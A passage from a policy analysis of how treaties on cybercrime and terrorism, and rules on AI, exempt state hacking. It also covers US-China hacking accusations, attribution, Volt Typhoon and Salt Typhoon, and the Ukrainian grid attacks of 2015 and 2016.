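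Permission from one government does not bind another. Suppose an intelligence officer in one country breaks into an electricity company's systems in another. The company never agreed, so prosecutors there can charge the officer. At home, the officer committed no offence, because they acted under orders and with statutory authority. Both countries may have fully implemented Article 7. Extradition would fail because the treaty generally requires that the act be punishable in both countries, so the charges would mainly limit where the officer can safely travel.

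Article 5, on sovereignty, does little to limit such operations. Its first paragraph requires members to carry out "their obligations under this Convention" consistently with sovereign equality, territorial integrity and non-intervention. Breaking into a foreign power company is not an obligation under the convention, so the paragraph hardly applies. The second paragraph adds that nothing in the treaty entitles a state to do in another's territory what only the other state's authorities may do. A police force therefore cannot cite the treaty as a licence to search a server abroad. But the paragraph does not prohibit state hacking, whose legality still depends on general international law, about which Britain and the African Union disagree.

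In practice, Article 5 may protect the attacker's government. Investigators who trace the intrusion to a foreign server have to ask the country where the server is located for the evidence, and they are unlikely to get much help if that country's own officers rented it.

The convention therefore exempts states implicitly, without a clause that permits intelligence services to hack. It requires governments to prohibit certain acts by their people, in wording that leaves room for official orders, and has no rule against hacking by governments themselves. It also expands governments' powers by letting members collect and share electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, expect intelligence agencies as well as the police to trade this data, and Human Rights Watch (2024) fears that abusive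 governments will use the new powers against critics who have fled abroad.

### An older model: bombs and nuclear material

Treaties against terrorism make the exemption explicit. The International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings, which the General Assembly adopted in 1997, makes it a crime to set off an explosive or other lethal device against a public place, a government building, a transport system or an "infrastructure facility". That last term includes facilities for water, energy, fuel and communications, so the convention covers the bombing of an electricity company.

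The treaty might not cover a soldier's acts, because Article 19(2) excludes what armed forces do during an armed conflict. It also excludes what a state's military forces do in the exercise of their official duties at any other time, "inasmuch as they are governed by other rules of international law". The drafters explained in the preamble that other law already deals with armies, and that leaving an act out of the treaty does not make it lawful.

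The 2005 convention against nuclear terrorism, which began as a Russian draft, repeats the exemption almost word for word in Article 4(2). Article 4(4) adds that the treaty does not address whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Without that sentence, the nuclear powers would hardly have joined a treaty that makes it a crime to use a nuclear device with intent to kill.

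The drafters' reason is a good one for armies at war. Humanitarian law has detailed rules on what soldiers may attack, and tribunals try those who break them. A terrorism treaty that overrode those rules would make every soldier who shelled a barracks a terrorist. The peacetime half of the exemption is harder to defend because it depends on the word "governed", and an act can be governed by a rule and still break it. Soldiers who blew up a foreign power station in peacetime would violate the UN Charter, but the terrorism treaty would still not apply to them.

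Governments have been trying to negotiate a general treaty against terrorism since 2000, and nearly all of them have said they want one. One of the main reasons they have failed is that they disagree about the wording of the exemption for military forces. Members of what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation proposed to exempt military forces only where their acts are "in conformity with" international law, which would hold soldiers to the treaty whenever they broke other law. They also wanted to exempt fighters resisting foreign occupation. Other governments would not accept these proposals, and the draft has been stuck for more than two decades.

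These older treaties also cover some hacking. Under Article 4 of the cybercrime convention, members must ensure that offences under other UN treaties they have joined are still offences when someone commits them by computer. The bombing convention adds little, because malware that opens circuit breakers is not an explosive and releases no poison. The nuclear convention could apply to a hacker, because it covers anyone who unlawfully damages a nuclear facility in a way that risks releasing radioactive material, provided they intend to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. But it exempts military units carrying out their official duties, so neither it nor Article 4 would cover hacking by those units.

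### The same gap in rules on AI

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first international statement on the risks of the most advanced AI. In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Britain had not invited Russia. The declaration mentions "intentional misuse" without specifying by whom, so read literally it could cover a government that used AI to black out a city, but it commits nobody to refrain from anything. A statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, who met in Seoul the following May, warned specifically of AI that could help "non-state actors" acquire chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign that one. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement about inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain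 refused to.

Binding rules on AI make the exemption explicit. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce dangers that include offensive cyber capability. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A private contractor that builds a hacking agent only for a spy agency is therefore exempt from the Act, as is the agency.

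The EU gave two reasons for the exclusion in Recital 24 of the Act. First, its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so the EU had no authority to regulate it. This is a real legal constraint, though the governments that insist on it also wrote it. Second, the recital calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military uses. The exclusion is only partial. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an intelligence service must still meet the Act's safety requirements for the public version, and these may affect what the service receives. The Act does not cover what the service then does with the model.

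The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. The drafters had to exclude defence because the organisation's founding statute has kept it out of the Council's work since 1949, but the national security exemption was optional. Several governments with large intelligence services, including the United States and Britain, took part in the talks.

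In each of these texts, governments justify the exemption by pointing to other law as covering the exempted conduct. This justification is strongest for armed attacks, which other law does cover, and weakest for pre-positioning. If an intelligence service uses an AI agent to hide a login in our electricity company's control room, the AI Act does not apply, because international law is supposed to be the better place for such questions. But governments have not agreed that international law forbids hiding the login.

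The cybercrime treaty may soon address AI as well. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also called for talks on a supplementary protocol that would add crimes. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the first proposals. China wants offences for terrorism and for deliberately spreading false information with AI, and possible liability for companies that should have known criminals were using their services. Russia's longer list includes terrorism, extremism, the criminal use of AI and a catch-all for other harmful acts. It also covers attacks on critical information infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

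The United States calls the exercise premature because the convention is untested and not in force. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap before anyone adds a crime. They have a strong case on AI, because the convention's offences do not depend on the tool. A criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a power company's systems already commits the offence in Article 7. A separate crime of hacking with AI would be useful mainly as a signal, or as a pretext for controls on speech. If it also worked through national laws that leave room for official orders, it would bind governments no more than Article 7 does. The committee is due to meet in January 2027, and members still have to agree on rules of procedure, including what role outside organisations may play.

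### Gangs that governments shelter

All these agreements depend on telling criminals from agents of the state, which is hardest with ransomware. Seger writes that most of the major ransomware gangs have links to Russia, and describes three kinds of relationship. The security services run their own hacking units, hire or support outside criminals when it suits them, and leave other gangs alone as long as their victims are abroad. Russians call this last arrangement *krysha*, or "roof". North Korea has less need for such an arrangement because its own state hackers do the stealing.

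Suppose one of these gangs locks our electricity company's computers, and the company's government asks Russia for help under the cybercrime convention. Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens, so the treaty would oblige it to prosecute them instead, without undue delay. An investigator in Moscow can open a case, find the foreign evidence unconvincing and close the case. If an officer had quietly approved the attack, the gang might also argue that it did not act "without right". The 2015 UN norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for attacks is just as easy to evade.

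Russia can act against cybercrime gangs when it wants to, and its willingness has varied with its relations with the United States. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. Biden pressed Putin about it the next month. In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 suspected members of another gang, REvil, and said it had acted at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and cooperation collapsed. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men, mainly over stolen payment cards, and released four of them in 2025 for time already served.

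Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* gives a more hopeful view of the new treaty. Article 63 lets a member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for cases between states, if negotiation and arbitration fail. A country could sue Russia for failing to prosecute or cooperate, which nobody can do under the Budapest Convention because Russia never joined. Ukraine has used a similar clause in a treaty on terrorist financing to bring Russia before the court.

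But members may opt out of that clause when they ratify. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, the only three states to have ratified so far, have all opted out. Russia did not opt out of similar clauses in the UN treaties on corruption and organised crime, and a state that opts out loses the right to sue others. Russia's reservations are still unpublished, so the hope of a court case is speculative. Even if a case went ahead, a judge would need evidence that the gang was in Russia and that the authorities had failed in a specific duty, and Russia would hold much of that evidence.

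The distinction between criminals and states still works reasonably well, except in countries where the government finds the criminals useful, which is where the most damaging gangs prefer to live.

### What partial agreements have achieved

Police have had successes against ransomware without any limit on state hacking. Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who carried out attacks for the REvil gang, after he crossed into Poland in 2021. Poland extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him in 2024 to more than 13 years in prison. In February 2024 British, American and other investigators broke into the systems of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang, and took down 34 servers, but LockBit had a new website within days. Israel later extradited one of its suspected programmers to the United States, while the man prosecutors call its leader is still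 believed to be in Russia.

Ransom payments give a rough measure of the takedowns' effect. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $814 million in 2024, 35% less than the year before. It attributed the drop partly to police operations and victims' growing refusal to pay. But gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year, so the takedowns seem to have reduced the gangs' income more than the number of attacks.

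None of these results came from the UN convention, which is not in force. Many of the countries involved belong to the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties in June 2026 according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). They also have extradition treaties and a long history of police cooperation, so it is hard to say how much the Budapest Convention added. The UN convention is most likely to help with countries outside this group. India and Indonesia, neither of which belongs to the Budapest Convention, signed the UN convention in September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Despite his doubts about Russia, Seger expects the UN convention to be useful for cooperation with such countries.

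There is demand for such agreements. Anjum and Abdalla point to the harm that online fraud has done in Africa and Asia, and link to an Interpol announcement of 1,462 arrests and more than $105 million recovered in a crackdown in Africa. Getting evidence from a foreign server in days instead of months would help police in Lagos or Jakarta, whatever the great powers' spies do. If criminals had fewer safe places, states would also have fewer gangs to use as cover.

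### How capable are terrorists?

Governments usually mention terrorists and criminals together, but there is much more evidence of serious cyberattacks by criminals. Criminals have stopped a fuel pipeline and locked the computers of many hospitals, while no terrorist group is publicly known to have blacked out a city or done comparable damage by hacking.

The Islamic State group tried harder than most terrorist groups to carry out cyberattacks. In 2015 a hacker from Kosovo, Ardit Ferizi, stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials and passed them to the group, which published them as a list of targets. The list endangered the people on it, but Ferizi had broken into an online retailer, not critical infrastructure. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, said that year that the group wanted to kill people by attacking infrastructure through computers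 but could not yet do it. Hamas has shown more skill at espionage. The Israeli army has several times accused it of using fake profiles of young women to put spyware on soldiers' phones.

The most destructive cyberattack in a terrorist group's name was probably the work of a state. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and filled its social media pages with Islamic State propaganda. French investigators later suspected a Russian group, and in 2018 Britain publicly attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. A rule that applied only to terrorists would have seemed to cover the attack at first, because the first day's evidence pointed to terrorists rather than a state.

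Two plausible reasons for the thin record are that guns and bombs are simpler and more frightening, and that few people who can take over a power company's control systems want to join a terrorist group. AI weakens the second reason. A group with money can already rent ransomware, and an AI agent may supply some of the expertise the group cannot recruit. The group would still have to learn how a particular company's equipment works and keep its access hidden long enough to use it. The warnings about terrorists are therefore reasonable forecasts of what better tools will allow, but they rest on much less experience than the warnings about criminals or governments.

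## The United States and China: one promise and many accusations

The treaties on crime and terrorism do not restrict governments' own hacking, but in September 2015 the United States and China promised each other to give up one kind. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage.

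The promise did not require the United States to stop anything it admitted to doing. In the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), President Barack Obama told reporters that the American government did not hack for commercial gain. Both governments could still spy on each other's ministries and armies, and they could still break into companies if the purpose was national security. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown the National Security Agency (NSA) trying to get into the systems of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and American officials defended this as security surveillance.

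Much of the rest of the agreement was about criminals. The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. Xi presented the agreement mainly as a joint fight against cybercrime, and told Obama in private that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but wanted Xi to show that the Chinese government was not sponsoring the thefts.

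### The infrastructure pledge that never came

In the weeks before the visit, negotiators had been discussing a more ambitious deal, according to *U.S. and China Seek Arms Deal for Cyberspace* (Sanger, 2015) in the New York Times. Each country would promise not to be the first to use cyberweapons to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Officials told Sanger that the deal would probably not cover the theft of trade secrets. At the summit, the presidents instead made a promise about trade secrets. On infrastructure, they only welcomed the UN experts' report of that July, with its voluntary norms. *Arms Control in Cyberspace* (Litwak and King, 2015) still described the infrastructure ban as under negotiation in October, but the two governments have never announced one.

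Neither has explained why. According to Sanger's report, the Americans had doubts of their own, since their cyber forces would worry about any peacetime limit on "beacons" and "implants". These are pieces of code hidden in foreign networks that monitor how a system works and can help in planning an attack on it. Robert Knake, a former White House official, said one thing to look for in the deal was a rule against "preparing the battlefield". The Harvard professor Joseph Nye thought a pledge might produce some self-restraint, but asked what it would be worth if nobody could verify it.

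Like the UN norm on infrastructure, the pledge would not have banned pre-positioning, because it covered only the use of cyberweapons. Each side would also have decided for itself whether a crisis still counted as peacetime and whether the other had attacked first. Obama's officials compared the effort to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after which the nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades.

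### Did China keep its promise?

Obama said at the news conference that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" The best-known attempt to answer it is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American company that investigated break-ins for its clients, studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American organisations' networks.

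Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. A further dip came just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought the Chinese side might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. American intelligence officials largely agreed that the change had started earlier and had other causes, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

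FireEye suggested three causes for the decline: Xi's reforms of the Chinese state and army, the public exposure of Chinese hacking, and pressure from the American government. The dates help to separate them. Xi's main reorganisation of the military's cyber forces came on the last day of 2015, too late to have started the decline. His campaign against corruption began in early 2013 and may have stopped some officers from using state hackers for private profit. FireEye had exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, yet the monthly count was still above 70 fourteen months later.

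American pressure fits the dates best. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies, the first time it had charged foreign officials with this kind of crime. The decline began around then. In the summer of 2015 Obama's officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions, and weeks later Xi made the promise. These dates make the promise look more like a result of American pressure than a cause of the decline, though they don't prove that the charges or the threat of sanctions changed Chinese policy.

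The true fall was probably smaller than the 90% that the headlines gave. FireEye could see only some networks, mostly those of its own customers. Companies often discover a break-in months after it happens, so a count for May 2016 published in June was probably too low. Some hackers had also become harder to detect. For example, one group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and added features to avoid detection. Still, these problems can hardly account for a two-year decline.

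Some of the hackers had switched to targets in other countries. FireEye described a group that had stopped attacking American organisations and was breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, told Reuters that another group seemed to have stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to government targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics.

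Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise. It is hard to say whether they violated it, because that depends on their intent. At one American technology company, hackers collected data about navigation software and packed it into files, apparently to steal it. A missile designer and a phone maker could both use that software. FireEye admitted that it often could not tell security espionage from commercial theft without knowing how the data was later used.

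Evidence of commercial theft built up again over the next few years. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three Chinese men with hacking several companies, including Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. One of them had allegedly stolen Trimble's trade secrets in January 2016, four months after the promise, though prosecutors did not allege in the charges that the Chinese state was behind it. A year after those charges, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two more men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies and other victims while working with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. China denied the accusation, and none of the five men has stood trial.

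So the promise probably prolonged a pause that had begun for other reasons. It is still unusual for two rival powers to agree publicly that one kind of state hacking is unacceptable, and they could do so because only one of them was thought to be doing much of it.

### How investigators work out who did it

Every accusation between the two countries depends on attribution. Suppose investigators find a hidden login at our electricity company. They start by comparing the intrusion with earlier ones. If the intruder used the same rare tool or the same rented servers as in five other cases, one group probably carried out all six.

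They then look for signs of where the group works. FireEye's clues include the language settings in malicious software and the hours when the hackers are active. Investigators also ask who could afford an operation of that length and who would want the information. FireEye wrote that it never finds a "smoking gun" and relies on many small pieces of evidence gathered over time. An intruder can plant false clues, though FireEye thought human error often exposes such tricks.

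Connecting a group to a government is harder still. The 72 groups in FireEye's study included military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. An intelligence agency may be able to settle the matter with an intercepted message or an informant, but it will rarely publish such evidence for fear of losing the source. Outsiders can therefore often confirm that a break-in happened and resembles others, but seldom who ordered it.

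### American accusations

Microsoft and the American government first described Volt Typhoon in May 2023. In February 2024, agencies of the United States and its allies gave a fuller account in a joint advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, available from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The intruders had been inside some networks for at least five years, and the American agencies judged that the intruders' choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. The agencies urged companies to search their systems for "living off the land" techniques, in which an intruder uses the administrative tools already on a computer instead of bringing in malware. This leaves little for a virus scanner to find.

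One victim, the public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, was much like our electricity company, only smaller. Volt Typhoon was in its network for more than 300 days, according to the industrial security company Dragos. The intruders took information on operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

The FBI broke up one of the group's networks of hijacked routers in early 2024, but the group had already begun building another. Researchers at Lumen, an American telecommunications company, described the new network in October 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). The hackers linked hijacked home routers and other devices into a chain, used it for about four hours on average, then cleaned up and took it apart. They could build a new chain in under two minutes, so the police never had a single network to take down. Lumen's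 researchers had notified hundreds of victims and warned that this was not a full count. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cited sources who said that US Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

Lumen sells security services, so it stands to gain from alarming findings. But it can observe traffic on its own large network without relying on American intelligence, which makes its evidence a useful check on the government's. That evidence supports the claim that a patient, well-organised group is hiding in infrastructure networks, but it is weaker evidence of what the group wants. Lumen's list of victims includes universities, telecommunications providers and defence contractors, which would all interest ordinary spies. The case for pre-positioning depends more on the victims in water, rail and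 emergency services, and nobody has publicly shown Volt Typhoon shutting anything down.

Salt Typhoon is the American name for a different campaign, against telephone and internet companies. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records from several companies and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government and politics. The hackers also breached a state's Army National Guard network. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published technical details of the campaign and named three Chinese companies that they said had supplied the hackers. China denied involvement. AT&T and Verizon confirmed that hackers had targeted them, and other companies could use the published details to search their own records, but the link to Chinese intelligence is harder for outsiders to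 check.

The Justice Department had to correct another accusation within two days. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which it linked to a state-sponsored group called QTFY. The department said a company in China ran the platforms for clients that included the country's civilian intelligence agency and military (CNA, *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, 2026). The supporting FBI affidavit described operations going back to 2018 (de Guzman, *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More*, 2026).

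The Justice Department's first announcement listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the group's victims, but the corrected one called them "targets", according to Vicens and Satter (2026), in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*. The hackers had breached only some of the organisations on the list, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*. An attempted breach is very different from a successful one, and few people outside the government could have noticed the mistake. The department deserves credit for correcting the statement in public, but the error gave China's government an easy argument for doubting the next one.

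The latest accusation came only days ago. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that American officials suspect hackers linked to China used an AI tool called ARTEX in intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

### Chinese accusations

China first responded to the Volt Typhoon accusations by saying the Americans had made them up. Its Foreign Ministry said in April 2024 that the hackers were a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power, with no state behind it. Chinese researchers added that American intelligence agencies had invented the Chinese connection to win money and surveillance powers from Congress. The researchers had a point about the first reports, which described the hackers' methods in detail but gave hardly any evidence for blaming the Chinese state.

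The gang theory is much weaker, because it would be strange for a ransomware gang to stay in a water company's network for years without demanding payment. Companies that see quite different parts of the internet, including Microsoft, Lumen and Dragos, have also reported the same activity. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting in Geneva four months earlier. The Americans present took this as an acknowledgement that China was responsible, although the remarks were indirect and China has never repeated them in public.

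China has also made detailed accusations. The oldest of the main three concerns Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In September 2022 China's national computer virus centre and the Chinese security company 360 accused the NSA of breaking into the university with 41 different tools. They relied on the same sort of clues as FireEye. Almost all the activity fell within office hours on the American east coast, with none at weekends, and many of the tools matched or resembled NSA software that had leaked online a few years before. Outsiders can compare a tool with the leaked software, but a match proves less than it seems to, because anyone could have used that software. The working hours are better evidence, but outsiders have to trust the investigators' account of them. The NSA did not publicly answer the accusation.

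The second case is the Asian Winter Games, which the city of Harbin hosted in February 2025. The virus centre counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' computer systems, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. That April the Harbin police put three people on a wanted list and said they worked for the NSA. The count of attacks isn't very informative, because any big event attracts automated probes from all over the world and the count may include every one that failed. The charge against the NSA rests on tracing work in which 360 took part. The company has been under American trade restrictions since 2020, and even 360 itself refers only to "clues" that point to an NSA hacking unit. The police did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to test the link to the three people they named.

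China's most serious accusation concerns the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the phones of the centre's staff in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers and deployed 42 tools there in 2023 and 2024. Someone who could shift the time signal could disrupt power, finance and transport at once. In August 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian described the alleged operation as pre-positioning for possible large-scale destruction and complained that the United States had never responded. Chinese analysts published a technical description of the attack, but outsiders cannot examine the centre's computers, and no company from a third country is known to have confirmed the account.

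Feng also quotes an unnamed expert about NightEagle, a group that allegedly works from the United States and steals secrets from Chinese makers of semiconductors and AI models. In one case it took emails from important accounts for nearly a year. If the US government ran such a group, it could say it was watching a military rival's technology and had kept its 2015 promise. Chinese officials could use the same defense for many of the thefts Americans complain about.

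Outsiders have been able to check more of the American evidence than of the Chinese evidence. Private companies in several countries have published their own findings on Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and some of the victims have spoken publicly. China's evidence comes mostly from its own agencies and a few Chinese companies that work closely with them. The Chinese charges may still be true, since breaking into Chinese systems is part of the NSA's job, and it would be surprising if the agency had not tried to break into a Chinese military research university.

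### What accusations are for

The most practical reason to accuse someone in public is to warn potential victims. The advisory on Volt Typhoon described what companies should search for, and Lumen notified hundreds of them that they had been hit. An accusation can also bring in allies and help prepare for criminal charges or sanctions. FireEye thought its 2013 report had given the US government more political support for confronting China, but Snowden's disclosures turned attention to American spying a few months later.

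Accusations are less effective at making states stop. Volt Typhoon relied more heavily on its disposable chains after the FBI's operation in 2024, and the group that FireEye watched in 2014 bought or built new tools. Both groups carried on, although exposure delayed them and cost them money.

China used to answer accusations mainly with denials. It now publishes technical reports and names suspects, as American prosecutors have done since 2014. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted the change in CyberScoop's late-2025 article *While White House demands deterrence, Trump shrugs*. One likely aim is to persuade other countries that both powers do the same things, so that American complaints carry less weight. China has reason to make this argument whether or not all its charges are true.

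American officials also want to back their accusations with threats. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in the autumn of 2025 that the United States had not done "a tremendous job" of showing China that its behaviour was unacceptable. A few weeks later, the administration halted a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon because it wanted to protect a trade truce, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Reuters' *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*. The plan also covered contractors involved in the campaign, and officials said it was "put on hold", according to Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency*. Reuters could not verify the story, and the White House did not immediately comment.

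If the story is right, the position had reversed since 2015, when the threat of sanctions helped persuade Xi to make a promise. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) argued that by December 2025 China had enough economic leverage to deter sanctions by the administration, which put trade ahead of its vow to strike back at foreign hackers. The sanctions might not have achieved much anyway. Michael Daniel, who ran cyber policy in Obama's White House, told CyberScoop that deterring espionage is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University said such threats lack credibility because everyone knows the United States spies too.

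### "What they do, we do too"

Five months later, on the flight home from Beijing on 15 May 2026, Trump made Lonergan's point. He told reporters, "what they do, we do too", and immediately added, "It's like the spying." The full exchange is in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026).

A reporter asked Trump whether he meant the spying or the infrastructure, and he replied, "I'm talking about spying." When the reporter pressed him about the code that China was putting into American infrastructure, Trump first said "you don't know that", then said it was "very possible" and added, "and we're doing things to them." He had told the Chinese that "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", and he called the situation a double-edged sword.

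The second answer gives some support to the CSIS reading that Trump's remarks conceded parity. Asked about sabotage code in power grids and water plants, Trump offered American activity as the counterpart. He also cast doubt on a finding his own intelligence agencies had published. A Chinese diplomat could now quote him in reply to any complaint about Volt Typhoon. Christopher Painter, the State Department's top cyber official under Obama, had made a similar objection to Trump's earlier comments in 2025, arguing that a president who shrugs off cyberattacks undermines officials who are telling other governments to take them seriously.

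The other reading is that Trump said publicly what everyone in the field already knew. Nextgov called the remarks a rare public acknowledgement of American spying, though there had been earlier ones. In June 2025 Trump had answered a question about Chinese hacking of American phone companies by saying "that's the way the world works". After Chinese hackers stole the personnel files of some 22 million people from the US government in 2015, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said "You have to kind of salute the Chinese" and added that the United States would have done the same if it could. James Siebens of the Stimson Center thought that Trump's 2025 comments stated an uncomfortable truth, and that a destructive attack that killed people would still bring a forceful response. Richard Harknett, a former scholar-in-residence at US Cyber Command and the NSA, thought the comments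 showed confidence in American abilities rather than complacency.

The second reading is better on spying, because the United States has never claimed that it does not spy on China, so Trump conceded nothing. On infrastructure, he was too vague to concede anything specific, since "doing things to them" could mean hidden code in Chinese power grids or only more spying. But American complaints about Volt Typhoon depend on the claim that it is worse than spying, and Trump did not distinguish the two even after a reporter gave him the chance. The Justice Department still made its accusation against QTFY three months later, but the remark made it harder for American officials to say exactly what they object to.

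### Is spying the same as preparing an attack?

In his first answer, Trump treats hacking as one activity that both countries engage in, and spies and saboteurs often need the same access. The Salt Typhoon hackers, who were listening to calls, could in principle have cut them off without breaking in again, and the "implants" that American officials wanted to protect in 2015 served for both spying and sabotage.

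American officials reply that the purposes are different, and they have said that Volt Typhoon worries them more than Salt Typhoon. A spy who steals personnel files exposes a government's secrets, but an attacker who cuts off the water may sicken or kill civilians. Pre-positioning is also more dangerous in a crisis because it creates pressure to act that stolen files do not. If engineers found a hidden login in the grid during a confrontation over Taiwan, their government might conclude that an attack was about to begin. The intruder's government might fear losing its access and decide to use it while it could.

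Spying and preparing for sabotage do differ, but mostly in the intruder's plans, which only the intruder knows. Outsiders can partly infer those plans by asking what a spy would hope to learn from the target. A telephone company carries officials' conversations, so espionage is enough to explain Salt Typhoon. A small town's electricity and water utility holds few secrets useful to a foreign government, except for information on how to shut it down. The same reasoning applies to China's charges. A military research university is a more obvious target for spies than a centre that broadcasts the time, so if the NSA did spend two years inside the time centre, China has good grounds to suspect more than espionage.

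This also suggests a simpler rule than the one negotiators discussed in 2015. The two countries could agree to stay out of certain systems, such as water plants and the controls of civilian power grids, whatever their purpose for entering. Nobody would have to prove what an intruder intended. Their spies would lose very little, because those systems contain so little for them to read. Their military planners would lose the means to switch off the other side's electricity and water, which neither government has publicly offered to give up.

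## Governments' own cyberattacks on civilian systems

Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and President Trump has hinted that American hackers did the same in Caracas in January 2026. Russia, the United States and others would have to give up attacks like these under a strict rule that forbade governments to disrupt each other's power, water or telephones by hacking, in war or peace. The UN norm is far looser, since it covers only intentional damage that international law already prohibits.

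### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened the circuit breakers while the operators watched. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. The intruders had got in months earlier through infected email attachments, then studied the networks and stolen engineers' passwords. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that connected control rooms to substations, and flooded a company's phone lines so customers could not report the outage. Crews had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

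The next attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the capital's electricity for roughly an hour. This time a program called Industroyer sent the commands to the breakers itself. It also contained code to disable protective relays, which cut the current before it can wreck equipment. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers wanted engineers to restore power without this protection and so destroy their own machinery. The code to disable the relays failed because of a programming error.

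Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the first attack, and researchers traced both attacks to a group known as Sandworm. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included both power cuts. Such charges are about the strongest public attribution possible without a trial. Russia has always denied responsibility. Neither attack is known to have used AI, and both came years before language models could write useful malware.

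### Poland, December 2025

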